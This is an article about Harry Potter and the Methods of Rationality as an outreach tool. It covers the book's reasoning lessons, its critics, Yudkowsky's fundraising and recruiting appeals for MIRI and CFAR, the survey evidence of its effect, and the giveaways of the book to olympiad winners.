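# Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality as a recruiting and outreach work

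## What the story is and how it teaches

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a Harry Potter fan fiction novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI). He published it free online, in instalments, between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and about 660,000 words, and covers a single school year. Yudkowsky meant it to teach methods of clear thinking, and some readers later joined the community and organisations around him.

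Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit he had co-founded, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its staff worked on how to keep an AI far more capable than people from destroying humanity, part of what researchers now call AI safety. Before the story, he had written a long series of blog essays on reasoning and AI, which readers call the Sequences. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality whose users came to call themselves rationalists. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit founded in 2012, taught reasoning skills in workshops.

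In J. K. Rowling's novels, the orphaned Harry grows up with his aunt Petunia and her unpleasant husband, Vernon Dursley. In HPMOR, Petunia has married an Oxford professor of biochemistry instead, and Harry has grown up among science books and private tutors. He arrives at Hogwarts, the school of magic, intending to use experiments to find out how magic works. Clearer Thinking (2015), a website on reasoning, said he had a "decidedly smart-alecky attitude". He befriends Hermione Granger, Draco Malfoy and the Defence teacher, Professor Quirrell, who turns out to be possessed by Voldemort, the dark wizard of the original books.

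The lessons start before Harry leaves home. His parents are quarrelling over whether magic exists, and a Hogwarts professor has come to give a demonstration. Before she raises her wand, Harry makes his parents agree on what the result will mean. If his father rises into the air with no wires attached, he may not call it a conjuring trick afterwards, and if nothing happens, his mother must admit that she was wrong. The scene shows readers how to decide in advance what would count as evidence, without discussing methodology.

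### The 2-4-6 task

Chapter 8 contains a fuller lesson, in a scene that one reader copied onto a blog as a reminder to try it on somebody (*Positive Bias*, 2014). Harry tells Hermione that he has a rule which some triplets of numbers fit and others do not, and that 2-4-6 fits. He writes the rule down, folds the paper and gives it to her to keep. She may test as many triplets as she likes, and he will answer yes or no to each. When she has finished, she must state the rule.

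Hermione tries 4-6-8, then 10-12-14, then 1-3-5, then −3, −1, +1. Harry says yes each time, and she announces that the numbers must go up by two. Without correcting her, he says that the test is harder than it looks and that 20% of grown-ups get it right. She tries 2-5-8 and 10-20-30, Harry says yes to both, and she concludes that the numbers must go up by equal steps. Then she unfolds the paper and learns that the rule is any three real numbers in increasing order.

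Every triplet that fits her guess also fits the real rule, because numbers that go up by equal steps also go up. As long as she proposes only triplets that fit her guess, she will hear yes, and she will never run out of them. To learn that her guess is wrong, she needs a triplet that breaks it but fits the real rule, such as 1-2-10, because Harry would say yes where her guess predicts a no. A triplet that breaks both rules, such as 6-4-2, would not help her choose between them, because both predict a no.

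Harry's explanation blurs this a little. He tells Hermione that she never tried a triplet that should get a no, and never heard a no, so "any three numbers" would have fitted her results just as well. But hearing a no is not enough. Yudkowsky had already taught the same task in one of the Sequences, also titled *Positive Bias*, where the student opens with 4-6-2, hears no, and still can't tell "up by two" from "up". Hermione's 2-5-8 was a proper test because her first guess predicted a no. The answer was yes, so she dropped the guess. Her mistake was not testing her second guess the same way.

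The task comes from the psychologist Peter Wason, who gave it to 29 psychology undergraduates in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). They had to write down a reason for each triplet and announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Six were right at the first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight triplets on average, and the 22 fewer than four. The mean ratio of triplets that clashed with a student's own stated reasons to triplets that agreed with them was 1.79 to 1 among the six and 0.24 to 1 among the 22. The most common wrong answer was Hermione's first one. Wason told students when they were wrong and let them continue, and in more than half of these cases the next triplet still fitted the rule he had just rejected.

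Harry's 20% is close to the actual six in 29, but those 29 were a single group of psychology students rather than "grown-ups" in general, and some of them found the rule at the second attempt. Yudkowsky's essay gives 21% and puts later replications at around 20%. Harry exaggerates when he adds that many of those who fail invent fantastically complicated hypotheses. Most of the wrong rules that Wason collected were simple, such as consecutive even numbers.

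Yudkowsky admits in the essay that he missed the catch when he first read about the task, even though he had read a good deal about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. He says the mistake happens below the level of words, and that people agree with the lesson and then do the opposite in the next sentence. The essay also pauses to let readers guess, but the scene adds a clever girl who has done everything that seemed sensible and feels cheated, then goes back over Harry's answers and cannot find a wrong one.

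Yudkowsky asked readers to work things out as well as sympathize with the characters. He promised in the preface that the story's mysteries were solvable, and near the end he tested his readers. Chapter 113 closes with Harry naked, holding only his wand, in front of Voldemort and 36 of his followers. Yudkowsky gave readers 60 hours to post a way for Harry to save himself from immediate death. If nobody managed it, they would get a shorter and sadder ending.

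### A side project

The story began as a distraction from another book. *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes its origin in an invented dialogue, mostly written in 2014, between Yudkowsky's 2010 self and a sceptic called Pat. The younger Yudkowsky is drafting a nonfiction book on rationality, and it is going slowly. In his off hours he tries writing something else, to learn whether all his writing has slowed down or only this book. He writes the fan fiction quickly and with little effort.

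Pat wants a better reason. The younger man replies that nonfiction conveys facts while fiction conveys experiences, and he fears that two years of blogging have passed on too little real skill. He also complains that other authors' geniuses speak many languages or feel alienated but seldom make good decisions, because a writer cannot invent a better decision than the writer could have made. His model was A. E. van Vogt's science fiction novel *The World of Null-A*, which he read as a boy and which gave him the idea that people who practise rationality ought to be impressive.

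Yudkowsky reconstructed this account when he already knew that the story had succeeded. A third speaker in the dialogue, who stands for Yudkowsky in 2014, doubts the explanation about writing speed. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky has said that the plot simply came to him while he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction. There is little doubt that he hoped to teach, but that may not be why he started writing the story.

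The nonfiction book stalled. Yudkowsky later reported that readers had found the drafts unexciting, and he suspected that the energy they lacked had gone into the first 63 chapters of HPMOR. He also thought that HPMOR and CFAR had already done much of the good he had expected from the book. Two other writers tried and failed to finish it. Work on HPMOR then slowed too. In a note preserved on the fan-culture wiki Fanlore, he recalled writing 365,000 words in nine months and then losing speed after chapter 63. He blamed the pleasure of reading reviews, a publishing schedule he should not have promised, and the foreshadowing he now had to resolve.

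### AI and the end of the world

HPMOR is a novel by an AI researcher, but no intelligent machine takes part in its plot. The closest it comes to AI is an early scene in which the Sorting Hat, the enchanted hat that assigns new pupils to their houses, reflects on its own self-awareness. One irritated fan quoted on Fanlore took this for a disguised lecture on machine consciousness.

The destruction of the world matters far more, though mostly near the end. Prophecies foretell that Harry will endanger the world. Voldemort captures him, makes him swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying it, and then orders his death anyway. Harry escapes, but the vow still stops him from sharing the secrets of magic as he had wanted to. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1 connected this with what Harry and Quirrell say about nuclear weapons,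 and read both as a sustained case for keeping dangerous science secret.

The story shares a worry with Yudkowsky's other work, that a bright, well-meaning person could get hold of a new power and end the world by mistake. Yudkowsky leaves the reader to draw the comparison with AI. He made his explicit appeals outside the story, in the author's notes and in a preface that listed job openings at "a related nonprofit" alongside the fan art and the audio version.

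### Critics of the text

su3su2u1, who had taught undergraduates, gave the book one and a half stars out of five and was hardest on its physics. In chapter 2 Professor McGonagall levitates Harry's father, which Harry finds an anticlimax, and then turns into a cat, at which he protests that she has violated the conservation of energy. Giving up that law, he says, destroys unitarity and allows signals faster than light. su3su2u1 replied that the levitation had already broken the law. More seriously, Harry has the wrong principle. Energy is conserved because the laws of physics do not change over time, a result due to the mathematician Emmy Noether. Unitarity is the quantum-mechanical requirement that probabilities always add up to one, and it can hold in a world whose laws do change and where energy is not conserved. The correction is sound, and it is awkward for an author whose preface promises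 that all the science mentioned is real.

The reviewer went on to call almost all the explicit science in the story incorrect, which is too strong. The same reviewer found a decent account of the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character when their situation explains it better) in chapter 5, and the 2-4-6 scene matches Wason's paper well. In his preface, Yudkowsky partly defends the story by warning that not everything Harry does is a lesson in wisdom and that advice from the darker characters may be dangerous. That warning is reasonable for a novel, but in a textbook it leaves beginners to work out which lessons are bad.

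A deeper complaint from su3su2u1 was that Harry mostly looks at things, thinks hard and knows the answer. su3su2u1 also took up another blogger nostalgebraist's point that expectations formed in a world without magic should be nearly worthless in a world with it, yet Harry's snap conclusions keep coming out right. Harry does run experiments, such as buying two dozen cans of a joke drink on the station platform to find out whether it really brings on surprising events. But the author decides how every experiment ends, so the story can show what careful reasoning feels like, but not that it works. Only the exam in chapter 113 required readers to do the reasoning themselves, and su3su2u1 objected that the proposed answers and Yudkowsky's own relied on magic whose rules he had never properly laid down.

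Several fans of the original books quoted on Fanlore disliked the lectures, and one compared the experience to reading Ayn Rand. Others thought it arrogant of Yudkowsky to borrow Rowling's world without having read past her third novel. He partly answers this in *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, a 2025 interview by Gretta, where he says the story is set in the world of Harry Potter fan fiction, which is not quite the world of the novels.

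Readers also disagree about whether the book has a plot. su3su2u1 complained that Harry sets out to uncover the secrets of magic, loses sight of that aim and drifts through other people's schemes. The writer Alexander Wales argued in a critique that the main plot does not begin until late. In 2026 WSCFriedman answered Wales with *Harry Potter And The Methods Of Rationality Is A Disney Movie About A Serial Killer*, which defends the book despite its title. WSCFriedman grants that the book has real flaws but finds a single plot from nearly the beginning and offers four readings of it, including a tale about being careful what you wish for and "Hannibal, But With Kids!" The killer is presumably Quirrell, the charming teacher who befriends Harry while planning to use him. On that reading, Quirrell is manipulating Harry during the chapters in which Harry seems to drift.

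The most common objection to the story is that Harry is insufferable. The hosts of the podcast We Want MoR (2019), discussing chapter 8, asked whether they were supposed to like this Harry or hate him. Yudkowsky told Gretta that Harry is Yudkowsky at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off", and that he intended the missing brakes as a flaw. Instead of adding artificial weaknesses, he surrounded Harry with stronger characters. Hermione beats him in every class except broomstick riding, and Quirrell is an older, wiser and more evil version of him.

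Readers who think that Harry suffers for his arrogance have plenty of evidence. He trusts Quirrell because they are clever in the same way, and at Quirrell's urging he helps break one of Voldemort's most devoted followers out of prison. Quirrell has Hermione killed and later takes Harry captive. But su3su2u1 objected that nothing in the story has lasting consequences. Hermione comes back to life, Harry's enormous debt to Draco's father disappears, and Harry kills Voldemort's assembled followers with a trick he thinks up on the spot. The vow is harder to dismiss because it still binds Harry after he wins the battle.

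## Recruiting and fundraising while the story was appearing, 2010 to 2015

HPMOR came out irregularly, so readers had to check the author's notes on hpmor.com for the next chapter's target date. Yudkowsky also used the notes to thank fan artists, recommend other people's fiction, and ask readers to help organisations associated with him.

Yudkowsky advertised workshops and other events alongside news of the story. In the summer of 2013, readers who came to the page of his *Author's Note Ch. 97* (2013) for news of chapter 94 also learned that CFAR would hold workshops near San Francisco in July and October and in New York in November. The July workshop had only a few seats left, and readers could also ask for a cheaper one-day workshop in their own city. In his progress report for October 2013, Yudkowsky announced a technical talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an HPMOR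 meetup on the same campus the next evening. He also asked readers to volunteer, online if necessary, as test subjects for CFAR's tests of ways to improve people's thinking.

By December he was advertising for a director of operations at CFAR, and in *Author's Note, Ch. 99-101* (2013) he suggested "God of Operations, Bringer of Workshop Order" as a better title. He told readers who wanted to be player characters, the ones who act in a game, that they had to involve themselves in "the Plot". He thought that, seen from a hundred million years in the future, the plot was probably the creation of AI or the next great advance in human rationality.

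Some items on the noticeboard did not support a cause. That autumn he sold T-shirts and auctioned a day of his time, and he told readers that the shop was his own and not MIRI's.

### The million-dollar offer

Yudkowsky made his largest appeal late in 2012, when he offered to work on the story full-time until he finished it if HPMOR readers gave a total of $1 million to CFAR. VNKKET, a LessWrong user and small donor, quoted the terms in a comment. Yudkowsky pointed out that CFAR did not pay him. SIAI, which did pay him, had agreed to let him make the offer.

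In December 2012, in the comments under the Singularity Institute's *2012 Winter Fundraiser* (2012), Yudkowsky explained why the institute was offering his time in return for donations to CFAR, a separate organization. He did not know of any good way to find more money or more core researchers for the institute "without rationalists", and he had spent years trying other things before LessWrong began to work. He thought that in the long run the institute needed CFAR to succeed. CFAR was young and had very little money, and if it failed, his backup plans were mostly to found it again.

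Luke Muehlhauser, who had run SIAI since November 2011, added in the same discussion that people who came through an interest in rationality tended to be more useful than those who came through an interest in futuristic technology. He found that people with good reasoning skills were usually easy to persuade of the basics of AI risk, while others often reached conclusions that seemed almost random to him, even after argument. He said there were many exceptions, including the investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's largest donors.

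Readers evidently did not raise the million, but Yudkowsky finished the story anyway. In August 2013 he was still thanking his employer for occasional paid leave of several weeks to write HPMOR, and in October he reported that he had written 739 words of the next update. CFAR was aiming for much less that winter, when a group of donors had promised to match gifts of up to $150,000.

### Matching drives

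The appeal of 14 August 2013 was more conventional. MIRI was running a matching drive, in which a few large donors had promised to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $200,000. Others had given $150,063, and one day was left. Yudkowsky told his readers that MIRI had received money from only 280 people in 2012, 20 of whom gave more than $5,000, and from only about 3,000 since its founding in 2000. A reader could take eighth place on the list of lifetime donors by giving $70,000, and one man had reached eighteenth place just by giving $200 every month.

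These figures made a small donor look important, which was fair given MIRI's size. Yudkowsky asked readers not to assume that somebody else was handling the problem, and to "act heroically". Anyone who had got that far in the story would have recognised the idea from Harry's lecture to Hermione on "heroic responsibility", the duty to make sure that something gets done even when it is officially someone else's job.

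The December note announced a more generous match. Thiel had put up $250,000 and would pay three dollars for every dollar from a new large donor. In Yudkowsky's example, a new donor who gave $2,500 and whose employer matched it would bring MIRI $20,000. MIRI (2013) later reported on the appeal's page that it had completed this drive. The notes advertised both drives to HPMOR readers, but MIRI also advertised the winter one on its blog and on LessWrong, so that drive's success is weak evidence of how much the story raised.

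### The paperbacks of 2013

In July 2013, Yudkowsky told readers that parties he did not name had begun giving away paperbacks of chapters 1 to 17. He said they wanted to reach exceptionally talented teenagers and young adults at places such as Stuyvesant High School (a selective public school in New York), the MIT campus and the offices of Facebook. Readers who lived near a likely place could offer to distribute copies, or argue for adding a place to the list of places.

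He also asked for testimonials, especially from academics, senior managers, former members of a programme for gifted children and contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school pupils. His stated reason was that the books would help the next generation "grow up cognitively reflective". He did not mention AI in this appeal, though he used the same set of notes to raise money for MIRI and announce its mathematical workshop. Later groups adopted the idea and gave full-length books to olympiad winners.

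By then MIRI had good reason to want mathematicians. In its December 2012 appeal, the institute said that twelve years of movement-building had produced enough supporters, and that it would now spend much more of its money on research. It planned to try hard to recruit top mathematical talent for its work on AI safety, which it called Friendly AI research. By spring 2014 it had three full-time researchers on the problem, so even one or two recruits would have made a noticeable difference.

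### Did Yudkowsky write it to recruit?

The best evidence that Yudkowsky did is *Author's Note 119* (2015), which he posted on 10 March, four days before the last chapter. It announced that MIRI was looking for at least one new executive who could start and run complicated projects unsupervised. MIRI was also "very much looking for competent mathematicians". Elon Musk had recently committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, for grants on improving the outcome of AI, and Yudkowsky gave this as a further reason for wanting mathematicians.

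Further down, he mentioned plans that were too complicated to summarise. As a comparison, he asked readers to imagine him trying to explain briefly why blogging about rationality for two years had been the best way to get a nonprofit to the point of doing useful mathematics on AI, or why Harry Potter fan fiction would be "a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists for that project". He was presenting the story as a scheme that sounds absurd but works, though he didn't say when he thought of it.

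In the same note he regretted having begun to hold the story to other people's standards, instead of treating it as "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime". This remark suggests that he did not think of the story as an important project in the early days, but it is compatible with the other remark, since he could write the story in his spare time and still hope that it would bring in mathematicians.

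Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation at the time. In an early author's note, quoted on the technology forum Hacker News on 28 May 2010, three months after the first chapter, he wrote that the stalled book was "in part" his reason and that his top priority was to have fun writing again. "In part" allows for other motives, but he does not mention recruits or money in the passage. A LessWrong user later recalled that the site had not linked to the story until about chapter 12, which would be odd if the story had been launched to recruit people.

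Some readers suspected that Yudkowsky was writing the story to spread his ideas. One participant in the Hacker News discussion guessed that he hoped to lead Harry Potter fans to rationality and then to LessWrong. Another joked that writing fan fiction was a strange use of time for somebody who was supposed to be saving the world. In October 2010 the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had just enjoyed the first ten chapters, thought it was an author tract, a story written to spread its author's ideas, but didn't mind.

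They may have been partly right. Muehlhauser quoted Yudkowsky as saying in 2009 that after years of getting bogged down at SIAI he had thrown up his hands and turned to "the job of creating rationalists". So a year before the first chapter, he already believed that the institute would find its supporters by teaching strangers to think clearly. A story that taught the same things would not have needed a separate recruiting plan.

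Yudkowsky and his employer, SIAI, came to use the story more deliberately to recruit and raise money. He had begun it in his off hours, but by late 2012 SIAI was willing to trade his working time for gifts to CFAR, and in 2013 it repeatedly paid him to write new chapters, which a small charity would be unlikely to do for a hobby. "Written as a recruiting tool" therefore fits the later chapters better than the early ones. Even in December 2013, though, in the note with the job advertisement and two fundraising appeals, he said he had kept an obscure mathematical pun because he remembered he was writing the story for fun.

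### Counting the readers on LessWrong

The first attempt to measure any effect was in the same Hacker News discussion. A participant linked to a traffic chart and observed that visits to LessWrong had risen when the story came out. Another read the chart as showing a rise from 20,000 to 100,000 visitors, but had not noticed many more comments or new posts. LessWrong was barely a year old and might have grown quickly without the story.

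In LessWrong's 2011 annual survey, 196 of 1,090 respondents (18%) said they had come to the site through HPMOR. The *2012 Survey Results* (2012) reported 262 (22.1%). Another 265 (22.4%) had been around since Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky had published most of the Sequences, while 23.5% had come through links on other blogs and 12.4% through friends. In 2013, less than four years after the first chapter appeared, the number who had come through HPMOR reached 400 (24.4%).

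In 2012, 659 respondents had read every chapter of HPMOR published so far and another 190 had started it. Together they were more than three times as many as the respondents who said the story had brought them to LessWrong. Most of the readers had found the site some other way, and some presumably picked up the story because people there were talking about it. Counting every reader as a recruit would therefore overstate the story's effect.

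A LessWrong user who analyzed the 2012 survey data found that people who had come through HPMOR differed a little from other users. They were younger and more often students. They also had less karma, the score users earn when others vote for their posts and comments, even after he allowed for how long they had been taking part. They reported the same IQ as everybody else. In 2011 the story had brought in 33% of the women who responded and 17% of the men, on a site where about nine in ten users were men. The gap looks smaller in the 2012 results, where women made up 14% of the people who came through HPMOR and about 10% of all respondents.

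The survey leaves out many people. The 2012 edition ran for 23 days, and its organiser knew people deeply involved in the community who never took it because they mostly went to meetups or used the chat channel. It would also have missed anyone who read the story and went straight to a CFAR workshop without ever looking at LessWrong, or who came through HPMOR in 2010 and had drifted away by 2012. These gaps could make the story's reach look smaller than it was. But a third of the respondents did not have an account on the site, so many of the people the story "referred" may only have read the site.

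Coming to LessWrong also did not necessarily mean working on AI or paying for it. When the organiser asked which catastrophe was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, 13.5% chose AI, fewer than chose an engineered pandemic or environmental collapse. Of the 961 people who answered a question about yearly gifts to SIAI and CFAR, at least three quarters gave nothing. The average was $309, which a few large donors must have pulled up.

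### Four donors

The claim that HPMOR brought MIRI some of its larger donors has one traceable source, MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). The *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Issa Rice began compiling, cites it for the statement that "several larger donors" first came into contact with MIRI through the story. In the review, Muehlhauser described asking nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the institute. Of the about 35 people who replied, four named HPMOR, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and the rest had found MIRI in other ways.

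So "several" means four, or roughly one in nine. MIRI did not name them or say how much they gave. Each gave more than $3,000, so together they gave more than $12,000, possibly many times that. In the twelve months from March 2013, MIRI took in about $1.66 million, more than half of it from three people: the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, who gave $525,000 in the currency XRP; Thiel, who gave $250,000; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave $100,000. MIRI did not connect any of the three with HPMOR, and Muehlhauser had already said that Thiel came to the institute through its material on the future of technology.

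The figure of four may understate the story's part. Muehlhauser asked about first contact with MIRI, and a reader who skipped the author's notes, moved on to LessWrong and heard of MIRI there would have named LessWrong. The figure may also overstate the story's part, because a person inclined to give thousands of dollars to an institute like MIRI might well have found it another way within a year or two. Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI had great difficulty winning donors who had not already spent a long time around effective altruism, rationality or the risks of AI. He therefore planned to steer most new contacts towards those communities instead of immediately asking them for money. If he was right, HPMOR was probably more useful to MIRI as an introduction to those communities than as a place to put a donation link.

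### The cost

In his March 2015 note, Yudkowsky also said that his writing had had both good and bad consequences for public relations, and that the bad ones had "costs for the projects I'm currently associated with". He said his writing was controversial and attracted people who wanted to sneer, including mainstream journalists. He thought that writing safely would ruin the fiction and his own pleasure in it. He was holding back the epilogue, set in the characters' seventh year at school, partly because he expected it to set off new controversies.

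He gave no example of a donor or researcher whom the story had put off, so the extent of the harm is unknown. But in the LessWrong discussion of the note, one reader who had really enjoyed HPMOR also feared that it made important beliefs look ridiculous by association. This reader wanted Yudkowsky to make it obvious that the story was not his day job, so that nobody could say MIRI's donors were paying for fan fiction. But in August 2013 Yudkowsky had already told his readers about the paid leave, in the same sentence in which he reported how much MIRI still hoped to raise.

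## Copies for olympiad winners, 2019 to 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a list of 23 recommended grants, included $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of HPMOR to the winners of two mathematics contests. The fund is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and makes grants for work meant to improve the long-term future. The list also included grants to CFAR, MIRI and several independent AI safety researchers.

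The contests were the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), held in Kyiv in 2019, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), due in Saint Petersburg in 2020. A group called EA Russia had oral agreements with the organisers of both to hand out the books as prizes. "Winners" meant everyone who qualified to compete, about 200 people at EGMO and 450 at the IMO. Only about half of IMO contestants win a medal.

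Dividing $28,000 by 650 students gives $43 for each set given out, which Yagudin called an upper bound. He expected the EGMO sets to cost $34 to $40 and the larger IMO order to be cheaper per set, which would bring the total below $26,000. Each set had four hardback volumes and about 2,000 pages. If one student in five read it, the cost per reader would be $215. Nobody could estimate the cost per person who went on to work on AI safety.

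Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who argued for the grant, based his case on his own observations of how HPMOR affects readers and on his views about rationality training. He thought olympiads select strongly for intelligence and more weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. Contestants are also too young to have chosen a university, so a book that teaches them to think more clearly might still change the course of their lives. Because many contestants are minors, he wanted the books to go through the olympiads' organisers, who had experience protecting young people.

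He called the team the weakest part of the case. He did not know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him. But he was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC, a summer programme on reasoning for mathematically gifted pupils, and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of HPMOR. Mikhail Samin, who led that printing, later denied that his team had coordinated with Yagudin and said he had been surprised to learn of the grant. If Samin is right, one of the fund's two reasons for trusting the team was mistaken.

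A private donor took over the grant while the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had to approve the fund's recommendations, was still deciding. People still cite the $28,000 as an example of how the fund spends money, even though the fund did not pay for the books.

### The dispute

Habryka posted the recommendations on a forum for effective altruists, where they drew more than 180 comments. One commenter attacked the HPMOR grant at length, saying that it felt right but lacked "evidence and careful analysis". The commenter objected that the novel hardly mentions EA, so it was a strange way to bring olympiad winners into the movement when introductions to EA cost far less than $43 and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer costs nothing. The commenter also argued that these teenagers seemed to need lessons in reasoning less than anyone, and was unsettled that EA Russia had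 made agreements before it had any money.

Yagudin easily answered the last complaint. He had asked the organisers whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor, but had promised them nothing. The grant did not replace any earlier funding.

Yagudin and Habryka had a partial answer to the question about cheaper books. Some of the organisers had read HPMOR and liked it, and Yagudin doubted that they would have accepted a book about EA as a prize. Habryka thought they would have seen such a book as recruiting material. So the realistic alternative at these two contests was probably no book. But nobody compared the grant with other ways of reaching the same students, or with other uses of the money. Habryka replied that grantmakers should back whatever they think is most effective, including on evidence they cannot easily share. That may be a good policy for a fund that takes risks,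 but it did not answer the critic's main objection. Another defender thought the HPMOR grant was one of the safest on the list.

The defenders had the stronger case on whether olympiad contestants need lessons in reasoning. Solving contest problems quickly is different from judging which questions matter or noticing that a favourite idea is wrong. Habryka had taken part in SPARC events that tried to teach these skills to olympiad winners, and he was confident that the winners lacked them. His experience is decent evidence that such pupils have something to learn, but weaker evidence that they would learn it from a novel, since SPARC's pupils had teachers.

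The two sides also argued about what the gift was for. Habryka said that it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade school pupils to join EA, and that he wanted to help them think about the long-term future and meet others with similar interests. Yagudin's application was closer to what the critic feared. He wrote that the books would let the EA or rationalist communities "establish initial contact" with about 650 gifted students, and he proposed adding a leaflet about both, made by CFAR. He agreed that HPMOR had little EA in it and hoped that the leaflet and the summer programmes would make up for that. He added that he had not approached the organisers as an effective altruist, because he was mindful of the risks to the movement's reputation. This is hard to reconcile with Habryka's reliance on the organisers to look after the pupils, since they could judge the gift properly only if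 they knew that a movement hoped to hear from the recipients.

The summer programmes were also the fund's reason for choosing mathematics over science or engineering. Pupils whom the book had interested could go on to SPARC or its European counterpart, ESPR, and other contests had fewer programmes like these. Habryka wanted to see how the mathematics grant turned out before paying for books elsewhere. Another commenter supported the choice with research by the economists Agarwal and Gaule. They found that IMO gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best American programmes. But Yagudin planned to give books to every IMO contestant, and only about one in twelve wins gold.

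Another concern was the size of the set. One reader estimated that it weighed two kilograms and thought it would be a nuisance to receive unasked. Several people preferred a booklet of the opening chapters, like the paperbacks of 2013, because a student might try 200 pages but leave 2,000 unread. A supporter of the full set replied that he had lent his printed copy to at least five people, perhaps one of whom would have read the story from a link, and that he had had less success with booklets. He also thought that a large prize from the olympiad itself would seem worth reading.

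They could have settled this by giving booklets to some contestants and full sets to others. Yagudin said there was no time to try it at EGMO but promised to consider the suggestions for the IMO, which was more than a year away.

### The 2020 olympiad

The pandemic made that plan impractical. The organisers postponed the 2020 IMO from summer to September and ran it remotely, so contestants sat the papers in their own countries instead of travelling to Saint Petersburg. Nobody could hand out the sets to all 450 contestants in one place, and posting such heavy parcels to about a hundred countries would have cost far more than Yagudin had budgeted.

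It is unclear whether any IMO contestants received the books or whether the donor got money back. The IMO took place, but Samin, who had no part in the grant, said in 2025 that it had been cancelled and that most of the money should therefore have been returned. "Most" is a reasonable estimate of the IMO's share, since 200 sets for EGMO would have cost $6,800 to $8,000 at Yagudin's prices, leaving at least $20,000 for the IMO.

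Later reviews also contain little information about the grant. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed the fund's grants from that round and the previous one, and judged 11 of the 23 he assessed to be at least as successful as expected. He published his reasoning on only two, neither of them Yagudin's, because he did not want to embarrass people whose projects had failed.

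One of the two was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Sempere put its cost at about 7 cents a view, but added that the videos' value probably depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was hard to measure. The figure of $43 a set likewise doesn't measure whether the books had any of these effects.

### The Russian edition

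Samin's project was much larger and had started earlier. In July 2018 he and about 200 helpers began raising money to print the Russian translation of HPMOR in three hardback volumes. They reached their goal of 1.086 million rubles (about $17,000) within 30 hours. By the time the campaign closed at the end of September, 7,278 people had given 11.4 million rubles (about $175,000), briefly a record for Russian crowdfunding. Samin had planned to print 1,000 sets but printed 21,000. He could not sell the spare sets because Rowling and her agents had refused a Russian publisher permission to release the book commercially.

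About 11,000 sets went to the campaign's backers. The organisers had also promised sets to school pupils and students who won olympiads, and began sending them in December 2022, more than four years after the fundraising. In an announcement that prog.world reposted as *We give the book "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking"*, they said the story popularised critical thinking and effective altruism, and that talented people who read it would be able to do more good. They had delivered 550 sets by then. Winners in mathematics and computer science could also get Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI under human control.

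Unlike Yagudin's contestants, these winners had to request the books by filling in a form, and a courier then delivered them. The form prevented unwanted parcels and gave Samin's team the winners' contact details. When somebody suggested leaving copies in the libraries of good schools, Samin preferred giving them directly to students because the team could then collect their contact details.

Samin's sets were also cheaper, at roughly $13 each, less than a third of Yagudin's upper bound. That figure combines the roughly $8 the campaign raised per set printed with Samin's estimate of about $5 for delivery within Russia. At that rate, sets for 1,500 winners would cost about $20,000, compared with $28,000 for Yagudin's 650. The saving disappears for winners abroad, because postage outside Russia was $40 to $100. The estimate also excludes the volunteers' time. Samin's team eventually spent the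 crowdfunded money and paid about 2.2 million rubles of their own for postage and other books. They used no EA money to print HPMOR.

By January 2025, Samin had contact details for 1,500 recipients who had won Russian or international olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology or chemistry (Samin, 2025, *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*). More than 60 of them had medals from the IMO or the International Olympiad in Informatics. These winners had received only about 7% of the print run. Another 2,126 sets had gone to Russian libraries, and about 6,000 were left. Samin asked for suggestions for the remaining sets, and people proposed giving them out at chess tournaments, giving them to medical students and putting them on hotel bedside tables.

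Samin expected winners to read the book, pass it to friends and pick up something of the outlook of EA. Emails would then introduce them to EA itself, careers advice and particular causes, and some would end up working on those causes. Almost none of these emails went out. Samin recalled only one, which told recipients who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and a couple of them became fellows. He had no time to do more, and the other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy. He thought that a researcher who knew the field and spoke Russian would do more good by offering each medallist a call than by doing most kinds of technical AI safety research.

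One reader mistook the project for Yagudin's and demanded to know why nobody had followed up a $28,000 grant. Samin pointed out the mistake, but the complaint about follow-up applied to his project too. If the book was valuable mainly for making talented people receptive to a later conversation, most of that value was lost when nobody began one. Another reader said that selecting "high-value targets" to help a movement was a cult tactic. Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about what was probably the most important problem humanity had faced, and to decide for themselves whether to work on it. His answer is easier to accept for students who had asked for the book than for a 16-year-old collecting a prize, although even those students had asked only for a novel, not for careers advice.

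### The 2026 survey

On 1 May 2026 the organisers reported on LessWrong that more than half of the recipients who responded had rated the book 10 out of 10 (*What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*, 2026). They had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, generate a page from their statistics, and warned that the page might contain mistakes outside the data. Their post did not give the number of respondents, the response rate or the wording of the questions. The organisers were still looking for readers for about 5,500 sets.

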